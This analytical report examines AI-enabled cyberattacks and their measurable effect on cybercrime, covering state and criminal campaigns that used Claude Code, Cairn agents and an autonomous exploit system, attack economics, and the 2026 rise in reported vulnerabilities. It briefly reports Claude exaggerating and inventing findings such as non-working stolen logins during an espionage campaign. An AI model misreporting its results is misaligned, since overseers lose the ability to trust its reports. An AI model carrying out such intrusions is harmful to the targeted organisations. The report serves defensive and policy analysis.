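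Sources differ on whether all 17 organisations were affected. The full report says the operation "potentially" affected 17, while Anthropic's shorter summary, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), says the criminal targeted them. The Japan Times (2025) wrote that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17. Anthropic lists data taken from a defence contractor, a financial institution and several health-care providers, so some of the break-ins certainly worked. It banned the criminal's accounts but did not report whether any victim had paid.

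### Espionage with human approval

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a second operation, which it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the success rate was about 10% to 17%.

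People chose the targets and decided when Claude could go from studying a target to breaking in, whether it could use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take. Claude worked alone between these decisions. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports four to six such decisions per attempt.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for a person to type. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and preparing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times match the shorter Claude times, and the longer match the longer, people contributed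 3 to 5% of the hours in these examples.

People could still have had a large influence, since a person could stop a whole attack after ten minutes of review. The estimate may also leave out some human work, because Anthropic can see how the group used Claude but not what it did with other tools.

The group had to check Claude's results because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Anthropic called this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, took the company to mean that such an attack was probably not yet feasible.

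Human approval also limits how many targets a group can attack. If each target needs five ten-minute decisions, one person would need 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days, to supervise attacks on 1,200 targets. A criminal who trusts the agent enough to skip the approvals is limited mainly by the cost of running it.

### More than 1,200 websites

Starting on September 25, 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The figures come from a Reuters investigation reprinted in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

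Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign. The hacker was using Cairn, an open-source platform where several agents share findings as they work towards a goal. Cairn's author says it was not meant for hacking. Some users had left its control panels open to the internet, so Fagerland could watch them work. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 panels that criminals were probably using. Fourteen belonged to this operation and held over 1,100 attack projects.

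The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Much of the work of giving the agents new targets also appears to have been automatic. In a typical task, the agents were told that the sites in a batch were real shops with plenty of traffic and that software had already checked that visitors could place orders. The agents then searched each site for weaknesses, and a successful break-in typically took them about 23 hours. Cairn lets a person add hints during an attack, but Fagerland thought the agents could carry out a complex intrusion from start to finish without human help.

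Unlike most other cases, this one has a success rate against real targets, about 8%, because the panels recorded attempts as well as successes. This rate can't be compared directly with the rate in the espionage campaign, where a government's hackers had picked large companies and public agencies. It is also weak evidence of how such attacks would fare against networks with good security teams, because a shop's website is often a much easier target.

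The count of successes depends largely on what the agents recorded, and Claude had invented successes the year before, so Reuters went through the records and contacted the victims. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the hack had affected a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses confirmed the break-ins, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a site run by one of its suppliers. The other victims did not reply. These answers make it likely that many of the recorded break-ins were real, but they cover only a few of the 100 companies.

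The hacker seems to have wanted lasting access to the shops' payment systems, to make money from it later. Reuters could not find out how much data the agents had taken. The campaign is good evidence that attacks by agents succeed, but much weaker evidence of how much they harm the victims.

Other cases from the same months caused losses. Another hacker whom Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data. In September, the security company Gambit reported on agents that had helped break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. In October, according to Forlini, an autonomous model attacked OpenCode, an AI coding service, for two days. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent the users' money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

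### When an attack pays

A criminal who cares only about money will attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

Fagerland estimated that the September campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4 for each of its 1,200 attempts. NorForge estimated around $5 for a single attack project, as reported in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). About one attempt in 12 succeeded, so each break-in cost about $50, including the cost of the failures. If tokens were the only cost, any shop where a break-in was worth more than $50 to the hacker would have been worth attacking.

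For comparison, a hypothetical person doing the same work by hand spends a day on each attempt. That time costs $400, and one attempt in 12 succeeds.

| Gain from a successful break-in | Average profit per attempt, agent at $4 | Average profit per attempt, person at $400 |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | −$2 | −$398 |
| $600 | $46 | −$350 |
| $6,000 | $496 | $100 |
| $60,000 | $4,996 | $4,600 |

The agent raises the profit from attacking the most valuable target by less than a tenth, but it turns a $350 loss on the $600 target into a $46 profit. In this example, every target worth between about $50 and $4,800 is worth attacking only with the agent. Cheaper attacks therefore matter most to organisations that used to be safe because they weren't worth attacking.

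NorForge makes a similar argument about real shops, saying that smaller online businesses are financially worthwhile targets for the first time, according to *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026). "For the first time" is probably an overstatement, because criminals have long used automatic tools to attack many small sites that share one known flaw. Unlike those tools, an agent can look for a different flaw when a site lacks the known one. In one case that impressed Fagerland, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, searched for other systems connected with the company, and reported getting into one of them after hours of trial and error.

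The hacker also seems to have preferred fairly busy shops, so the campaign does not show that criminals now attack every site worth more than $50. A criminal with a limited budget would still start with the most profitable targets.

The $50 also leaves out the servers, the time spent setting up the attacks, the work of turning access into money, and some risk of prison. If the hacker spent 100 hours on the campaign and valued each hour at $50, the total cost would double to $10,000, or $100 per break-in. If only one break-in in ten brings in money, each of those must earn at least $1,000 for the campaign to break even. That is still cheap for a criminal who steals card data from a busy shop, but it is 20 times the original $50.

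The same formula shows that defences can still deter criminals. If shops reduced the chance of success from one in 12 to one in 120, the token cost per break-in would rise from $50 to $500, and criminals would lose money on the least valuable shops. Cross argues that failed attempts are now too cheap to deter attackers. That is true of a single failure, but not of the 119 that a criminal would have to pay for, on average, before each success.

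### Attacks with nobody in the loop

On November 16, 2026, Google reported an attack system that its researchers called exploit_agent. The system waited for software makers to release security patches, worked out what flaw each patch fixed, and used that flaw to attack sites. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google's quarterly report on criminal and state use of AI, presents the system as part of a move from simple prompting to teams of autonomous agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack in which AI carried out the entire intrusion without human involvement.

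Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The closest case in its September report was probably that of a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details in under six hours (CyberInsider).

The researchers found exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed. The server also held data from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. The data shows that the operators had broken into real sites, but it doesn't by itself prove that the autonomous system did it, because the server also held separate scripts for several stages of an attack. Google named no group or government. It inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian. This is modest evidence,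 because programmers reuse each other's code and can write misleading comments.

Several companies have now each announced a first attack of this kind. In November 2025, Anthropic called the espionage campaign the first documented attack that AI had largely carried out without human intervention at scale. Which attack was first depends on which human decisions one counts, as the table shows.

| Case | Who chose the targets | What people did during the break-ins | Known result |
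|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | The criminal, using the results of scans | Directed the work | Stolen data and ransom demands |
| Espionage, 2025 | People | Approved the main steps | A handful of intrusions |
| Online shops, 2026 | The hacker, partly through an automatic process | Apparently very little | Access to sites of over 100 companies |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Apparently its operators, who favoured French sites | Nothing, according to Google | Data taken from victims |

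The last two cases are more alike than the word "first" suggests. In exploit_agent, unlike in the other case, a new patch could start an attack, so nobody had to tell the system which flaw to look for. People had still built it, connected it to several AI models and set it running, so the claim that no human was in the loop applies only to the break-in itself.

Google expects more attackers to work from patches because a patch narrows the search. In the formula, this lowers the cost of an attempt. The case of two flaws in PaperCut's print management software suggests that owners may have little time to install a patch. Riley reports that security researchers using language models built working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes it relied on such models.

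Speed also produces many useless exploits. According to Otto, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the October 21 PHP patches, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Unsupervised agents also tend to leave many traces, which Google thinks makes them easier to detect for now, though this only helps sites that someone is monitoring.

Full autonomy was still unusual even in Google's report. In other intrusions, attackers used agents only for individual steps. One attacker used Cairn during an attack on an American aerospace organisation, and another used a different open-source system to scan organisations in Asia for weaknesses.

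### 832 banned accounts

Companies tend to publish their most striking cases. Anthropic said the examples in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), "aren't typical misuse", according to WDBO. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares what each account did with the tactics and techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

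Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to help develop attack capabilities, usually malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Four in five of the whole group had used Claude Code, so most had a tool that might have carried out attacks itself, but they still used it mainly for assistance.

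The 6.5% may be too low because Anthropic bans accounts when it discovers misuse. An attacker caught writing malicious software never gets the chance to use Claude inside a network. Attackers may also have switched to other tools for the later stages, where Anthropic could not see them.

The accounts are not a random sample of criminals, or even of banned users, because Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to compare with the catalogue. The accounts also exclude people who used other companies' models or ran an open-weight model at home, and those whom Anthropic failed to catch.

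### What the risk scores measure

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for how threatening the person appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact.

Murray and colleagues multiply their factors, so if the chance of success is zero, the expected damage is zero too. Adding the parts instead can give a substantial score to a beginner who means no harm but accidentally gets a model to write a working attack program, or to a criminal who has written malicious software but never used it. Such a score helps a company decide which accounts to investigate first, but a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded or was likely to.

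The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Many accounts may have been just below the boundary, so this 1.7-fold increase doesn't mean the average attacker became 1.7 times as dangerous. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in every score would produce the whole change.

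Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. For it to explain the whole rise, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk user, relative to a lower-risk one, would have had to grow to about two and a half times its earlier level. That is a large change, but the timing makes some effect plausible. Anthropic began building a detector for activity like that in the extortion case by August 2025, shortly before the second half of the study began, and expanded its detection again after the espionage campaign.

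Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what people asked for. Use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use to develop attack capabilities fell by 12%. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, which suggests that investigators weren't just recording more about each person. But a detector aimed at activity inside networks could have produced the same pattern by catching more of the people who did it. Most likely, attackers' behaviour and Anthropic's detection both changed, but the published figures can't separate the two.

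People who used AI to move around inside networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This difference is partly to be expected, because the score counts how much the model contributed and how serious the impact could be, and someone who uses AI inside a victim's network will usually score higher on both.

### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues also tested whether more skilled attackers had higher scores. Skill is part of the score, so they removed it first. The correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in that score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

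This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do work that used to require experts. It does not show that they do it as well as experts, because neither the score nor the number of techniques measures success. The way accounts were selected could also make the correlation between skill and risk look weaker than it is. If Anthropic was more likely to investigate people who seemed either skilled or dangerous, the study would miss many who were neither, and including them would strengthen the correlation.

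CyberScoop describes Anthropic's September report as finding that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The correlation is too indirect to support so strong a claim. The espionage campaign suggests that state hackers still had one advantage, at least in 2025. Its operators received the maximum risk score of 100 although they used only 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold the group had built, which let Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another.

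Such a scaffold gave the group an advantage only while other attackers lacked one. The study ended in March 2026, and by that autumn a criminal could download Cairn, write a few lines of instructions, and have agents attack a shop.

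## Has AI increased cybercrime overall?

Americans reported record losses to internet crime in 2025, but losses grew faster before AI chatbots became popular. None of the main public totals shows that AI had made cybercrime grow faster by the end of 2025. But the totals are too rough to rule out a substantial effect, and they stop before the strongest models of 2026 appeared.

### Losses reported to the FBI

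The longest series comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the public reports online crime to the FBI. It counts what people report, not what a court or an investigator has confirmed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints for the year and gives these losses:

| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
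| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses more than doubled in the two years to the end of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period. Losses then took three years to double again. Coding agents such as Claude Code came into wide use during 2025, when annual growth in losses slowed from 33% to 26%. The increase in dollars was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2024 ($4.3 billion against $4.1 billion), which could be called a small acceleration, but neither measure shows a sharp change.

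Most of this money has little to do with breaking into computers. Fraud, such as fake investments, accounts for 85% of the losses. The FBI groups five other kinds of crime as "cyber threats": data breaches at organisations, ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until somebody pays), other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and the takeover of people's phone numbers. Adding up the five gives a series closer to hacking:

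| Year | Complaints, all five types | Reported losses, all five types | Ransomware complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8,826 | $666 million | 2,825 |
| 2024 | 8,370 | $414 million | 3,156 |
| 2025 | 10,153 | $518 million | 3,611 |

Hacking complaints fell in 2024 and rose by 21% in 2025, the year coding agents spread. That was only slightly more than the rise of about 18% in complaints of all listed types. Complaints of credit card and cheque fraud rose by 46%, and complaints of threats of violence more than tripled. Coding agents are of little use for threatening violence, so something else must also have pushed complaints up, perhaps that more people knew where to complain. Hacking losses in 2025 were still 22% lower than in 2023.

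Those loss figures are also much too low. The FBI's ransomware figure, $32 million for 2025, usually leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. A single ransomware attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that year stopped production for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Figures that omit most of the damage can still show a trend, but only if they omit about the same proportion every year.

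### How breaches begin

Verizon, a telecoms company, collects records of security incidents from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and investigators. It counts an incident as a breach only if data definitely reached someone who had no right to it. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, more than any earlier edition. The high count is weak evidence of how much crime there was, because Verizon had recruited more contributors and collected more data in bulk on ransomware gangs and large extortion campaigns.

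The share of breaches that begin in a particular way is more informative. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before, making this the most common way in for the first time. The share that began with stolen login details fell from 22% to 13%, though about a third of that fall comes from a change in Verizon's categories.

The rise in exploitation is consistent with AI helping criminals, but software owners had also become slower to fix flaws. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers were known to be using rose from 32 to 43 days, and the typical organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame slow patching more than AI. The age of the flaws supports this view, since 80% of those that attackers exploited almost every day had entered the CVE catalogue before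 2024 and nobody needed AI to discover them. AI may still have helped criminals write exploits for old flaws or try them on more targets.

Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages, is a rough test of AI's effect on cybercrime. Verizon studied how hackers banned by Anthropic had used AI to get into systems, and found that 44% of those uses involved phishing. But 16% of breaches began with phishing in both years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write better English without making companies more likely to fall for the messages. The flat share doesn't prove this, because phishing breaches and all other breaches could have doubled together.

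### Ransomware and stolen cryptocurrency

Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, and the company Chainalysis estimates their income by tracing payments. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* describes the 2025 decline as the second yearly fall in payments. That fall may well disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which it later raised to $892 million. Its first estimate for 2025 is 1% higher than its first for 2024, and if it grows by the same proportion, it will reach $900 million. The gangs' income was therefore roughly flat.

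The 50% rise in claimed attacks is the most striking change in any of these series, but it could occur without any increase in attacks if fewer victims paid. Chainalysis takes the figure from eCrime.ch, which counts the victims that gangs claim. Gangs name victims publicly to press them to pay, so a company that pays at once may never be counted. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies every year and name only those that refuse to pay. If the share that pays falls from 40% to 10%, the number of named victims rises by 50%, from 600 to 900, while the number of attacks stays the same.

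Victims did become much less willing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. But Chainalysis seems to calculate this share from the same claims used to count victims, so a wave of false claims would both raise the victim count and lower the paying share.

Other sources suggest a smaller rise in attacks. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 12% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, and ransomware's share of the breaches Verizon recorded rose from 44% to 48%. Ransomware attacks probably increased, though by less than 50%, and none of these sources shows how many of the extra attacks depended on AI.

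Thefts of cryptocurrency itself are an even worse guide to the trend, because a single theft can decide whether the yearly total rises or falls. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in 2025, about 59% of it for North Korea. The FBI put the February theft from the exchange Bybit alone at $1.5 billion.

### Counts of "AI-enabled" attacks

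Security companies report much larger increases. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. The article doesn't explain how CrowdStrike decides that an adversary is AI-enabled. If one sign of AI use is enough, the figure may include attacks in which the adversary used no AI.

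In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year. Analysts know of 18 groups that use AI in the first year and 34 in the second. Attacks by groups known to use AI rise 89%, from 180 to 340, while the total stays at 1,000. The 16 additional groups may have just started using AI, or analysts may have just discovered that they were already using it.

The evidence that an attacker used AI varies greatly in quality. It is strong when malicious software contains instructions for a language model or investigators recover the attacker's chat logs, but weak when they have only an unusually well-written email or tidy comments in code. Even strong evidence of AI use may be little help in judging harm. CrowdStrike found that LameHug, a Russian espionage program that queries a language model, was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malicious software.

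*Threat Actors Embrace AI* (ASIS International, 2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four breaches over the past year, 56% more than in IBM's 2025 figures. If both figures are shares, the earlier one was about 16%. A share of breaches can rise while the number of breaches falls. For example, if AI plays a part in 160 of 1,000 breaches one year and 200 of 800 the next, its share rises from 16% to 25% although there are 200 fewer breaches. As AI becomes an ordinary office tool, criminals will probably use it for ordinary work too, and the share could approach 100% without AI causing any additional crime.

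These companies profit when customers worry about AI. CrowdStrike (2026) quotes its own head of counter-adversary operations, who describes "an AI arms race" that security teams can win only by being faster than their attackers, and the company sells products for that purpose. It also found that intruders took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another, which it calls a 65% increase in speed over 2024. Defenders therefore have less time to react, but the increase in speed doesn't show that there were more intrusions. CrowdStrike's figures may still be accurate, since its customers' networks give it evidence that few others have, and criminals' use of AI probably did rise sharply in 2025.

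The claims also tend to get stronger as they are repeated. Verizon's 31% covers all breaches that began with a vulnerability, whether or not anyone used AI, and its report sums up its advice to defenders as "Refinement, not revolution". The press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes AI as "fundamentally reshaping" the industry and puts the 31% under a heading about "an AI world". Three days later, the title of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) linked the 31% to AI-assisted attacks.

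### Who can tell that a criminal used AI?

Victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A company sees strange logins, missing files or a ransom note, and these look much the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Verizon's analysis of Anthropic's data found that, in the typical case of AI help, at least 55 known malicious programs already used the same technique, so an investigator who finds that technique has no particular reason to suspect AI.

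In 2025, the FBI began labelling complaints as "AI related" when the information in them refers to AI. It labelled 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, including only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints. The low ransomware count is far more likely to reflect what victims could see than how many gangs used AI. The label can also cover crimes committed without AI, since a complaint about shares in a fake AI company refers to AI.

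Even if AI had caused all of the $893 million in losses, that would be about a fifth of the increase in losses between 2024 and 2025. AI's contribution could be larger, because many victims never find out that AI was used, or much smaller, because many of the frauds would have worked without it. There is only one year of data with this label, which is too little to show a trend.

AI developers' records don't fill the gap, because each company sees only its own users. For example, the 832 accounts Anthropic banned were all Claude accounts. Adding up every developer's bans would count some people twice, such as the firewall attacker, and would still miss anyone who ran an open-weight model privately.

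Even with better records, researchers would have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI to measure its effect on total crime. Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies a year and starts using AI to write its ransom notes. All 100 attacks now involve AI, but the gang would have carried them out anyway, so AI has added none.

### What would show a net increase?

The best evidence would come from regularly surveying randomly chosen organisations with the same questions each time, because this would include victims who never report the crime. If AI agents increase crime, break-ins should start rising faster soon after agents become common. They should also rise faster than crimes for which agents are little use, so the comparison with threats of violence is helpful. A third sign would be a drop in attacks after a developer banned many criminals or withdrew a model they relied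 on.

Yearly totals are a poor way to tell whether AI has increased cybercrime. Before 2025, losses in the FBI's series grew by 21% to 64% a year, so any 2025 total from about $20 billion to $27 billion would have looked normal. The actual total was near the bottom of that range. If growth would otherwise have slowed to 15%, then AI or something else added about $1.8 billion, but nobody could tell that from the table.

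Changing the totals would also take more than a few capable criminals. The hacker who used agents against online shops got into over 100 companies in about three weeks. At that pace, one person would break into some 1,700 companies a year, about 8% of the number of breaches in Verizon's collection. A dozen such people working all year could nearly double the collection if every victim noticed and the records reached Verizon. One such person might not change it noticeably, since most victims stay silent.

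### What could hide one?

Better defences could cancel out the effect of AI, for example by halving the chance that an attack succeeds while AI doubles the number of attempts. AI would still have made victims worse off, since the better defences alone would have halved the damage. Verizon's figures show little sign of this in patching, which got slower in 2025. It is more plausible for ransomware, where more victims refused to pay.

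Police action could have a similar effect. Chainalysis notes that police operations and sanctions increasingly targeted companies that rent servers to criminals, which raised the gangs' costs. But some of these gains were short-lived. In June 2025 an international operation disrupted two widely used criminal programs, Lumma Stealer and DanaBot, but according to Verizon their developers restored services within days. The FBI counted 63 new ransomware variants that year.

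Under-reporting distorts the trend in cybercrime only if the share of victims who complain changes. If crime rises by 25% while that share falls from 20% to 16%, the number of complaints stays the same. It is just as possible for complaints to rise without any increase in crime if a larger share of victims complain, and the growth in complaints of almost every kind in 2025 suggests that people may have been reporting more.

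The most important gap in the evidence comes from delay. Verizon's data on breaches ends in October 2025 and the FBI's data on complaints in December 2025, months before Mythos Preview and the agents that attacked shops in autumn 2026. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks in November 2026, but this, like CrowdStrike's figure, is evidence of criminals' use of AI, not of the total amount of cybercrime. According to ASIS International, IBM found that organisations took an average of 247 days to discover and contain a breach. At that rate, a company breached in early April 2026 would have contained the breach in early December. Any effect of the 2026 models on total cybercrime should therefore begin to appear in the yearly reports for 2026, which will come out in 2027.

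## When reports jump after a model release, did the model cause it?

AI is probably the main reason the number of reported software flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the release of Claude Mythos Preview explains only part of the rise. The count was already climbing before the release, Anthropic announced the model together with a large gift of computing credit for finding flaws, and a strong rival model followed within weeks.

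### The jump

Epoch AI counts the security flaws added to the CVE catalogue that are rated high or critical, meaning at least 7 on a severity scale from 0 to 10. To keep out unreliable entries, it includes only flaws published by 21 organisations behind widely used products, such as Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and the Linux project. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, these organisations had never published more than about 490 such flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

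The rise continued into the autumn. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), updated on December 5, gives monthly figures for everyone who assigns CVE entries, not just the 21:

| Month | High or critical | All entries | Share high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | 3,983 | 41% |
| January 2026 | 2,035 | 4,275 | 48% |
| March | 2,926 | 5,923 | 49% |
| April | 2,561 | 5,649 | 45% |
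| June | 4,125 | 7,815 | 53% |
| July | 5,421 | 9,756 | 56% |
| August | 7,045 | 12,252 | 58% |
| October | 8,492 | 17,001 | 50% |
| November | 7,995 | 17,223 | 46% |

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on November 13. November's small fall in serious flaws may disappear, because 1,493 of that month's entries had no severity rating yet.

### What could have changed

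The number of published flaws depends on three things:

flaws published = spending on searches × flaws found per dollar × share of findings published

A more capable model helps people find more flaws with the same money and time. Free credits and public attention increase the money and time that go into searching. Disclosure rules affect how many findings get published and when. Reports can therefore rise fivefold without a fivefold change in any one of these. For example, if people put in three times as much money and time, and find two thirds more flaws for the same amount, they find five times as many flaws.

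Companies also spend more on searching when they hear that a model is good at it. So the announcement of Mythos Preview could have caused a large rise in reports even if the model was only slightly better than the one before it. To find out how much the model's skill mattered, we would have to know what the same people would have found with an older model and the same budget.

### Growth before April

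Reported flaws were increasing long before AI could find them. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to monthly counts since 2017 and found that growth sped up in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Some of the later growth came from changes in record-keeping. In February 2024, the Linux project began assigning its own CVE entries, and it has since assigned them to thousands of bug fixes.

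Epoch's totals grew by 40% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At 40% growth, the first eleven months of 2026 would have brought about 59,000 entries, but the actual number was about 106,000. Growth at that rate can therefore explain roughly a quarter of the increase over the same months of 2025. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 entries for all of 2026, and the count passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

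The first increase is hard to attribute to Mythos Preview alone because it began before Anthropic announced the model in April. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* tracks twenty large companies and projects, and their counts were already climbing in February and March. Across all organisations, reports of serious flaws reached a record in March and fell in April. Epoch points out that Anthropic had used the model to find flaws before announcing it, which may have added to the March count. But other models were finding flaws too, including Opus 4.6, which found some in Firefox. In April, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, could find only 40 CVE entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that explicitly credited Project Glasswing.

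### Revised figures and harsher ratings

Epoch AI's published numbers have changed because organisations amend their entries and add severity ratings later. The old monthly record rose from roughly 440 to roughly 490, and the June count rose from about 1,500 in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of July 8 to about 1,550. June's count is now a little over three times the old record, down from about three and a half times, so the revisions don't explain the jump. Later revisions to the overall count were tiny, with October's total going from 17,004 to 17,001 between November 21 and December 5.

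Harsher ratings explain at most a small part of the rise in serious flaws. If people had only begun rating medium flaws as high, the number of serious flaws would have risen but the total would not. The total for October was 4.3 times the 2025 average, and the number of serious flaws was 5.2 times its average. If the serious share had stayed at 41%, October would still have had about 7,000 serious flaws, compared with the actual 8,492.

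Some of the higher ratings may be correct. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks tried Mythos Preview on their own software and saw it combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. A company that learns that a minor flaw can be used this way has good reason to treat it as more urgent.

### Delays and batches

People who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and wait before publishing it. Anthropic's standard wait was 90 days. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* calculated that reports filed on the day of the announcement would reach their first publication deadline on July 7. A steady stream of discoveries from April could therefore have looked like a jump in July.

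Delays in publishing flaws change when they appear in the count but don't add to the total. If the summer's figures had come from one backlog, the count would have fallen once organisations had published that backlog. Instead, the count rose for three more months after July and stayed about level in November.

Shortening the wait before flaws are published can itself cause a temporary jump in reports. Suppose an organisation finds 100 flaws a month and publishes each after three months. If it cuts the wait to one month and applies the new rule to reports already waiting, it will publish 200 extra flaws at once, even though it found no more than usual. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced such a cut on November 16, to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic publishes too few reports to change the total much, but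 the effect could be visible if large software makers did the same.

Vendors publish fixes in batches, so counts for single months are unreliable. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its main July release, 418 in August (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*) and about 974 in September (Veracode, 2026, *CISO Risk Intel Brief*). Oracle publishes once a quarter, and its October release had 1,209 CVE entries (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*). Oracle's schedule includes July but not June, which exaggerates the increase between those months in Epoch's group of 21. Comparing the same month in different years avoids this problem. Poleg's twenty vendors published 433 serious flaws in July 2025 and 2,363 in July 2026.

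### Did money or skill find the flaws?

Project Glasswing gave its partners up to $100 million in credits to run Mythos Preview. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. An effort that large would probably have found many flaws with an older model too.

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Palo Alto Networks wrote that models including Mythos Preview and OpenAI's had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon Web Services found Mythos Preview better than earlier models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared the model with elite security researchers, though the model had not found any entirely new kind of flaw. These organisations know their own software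 well, but few of their reports separate the model's skill from the effort they put in. Mozilla's comes closest to a comparison. Its search with Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model, according to a summary of Anthropic's update by daily.dev. That would be strong evidence of greater skill if both searches had used the same amount of computation.

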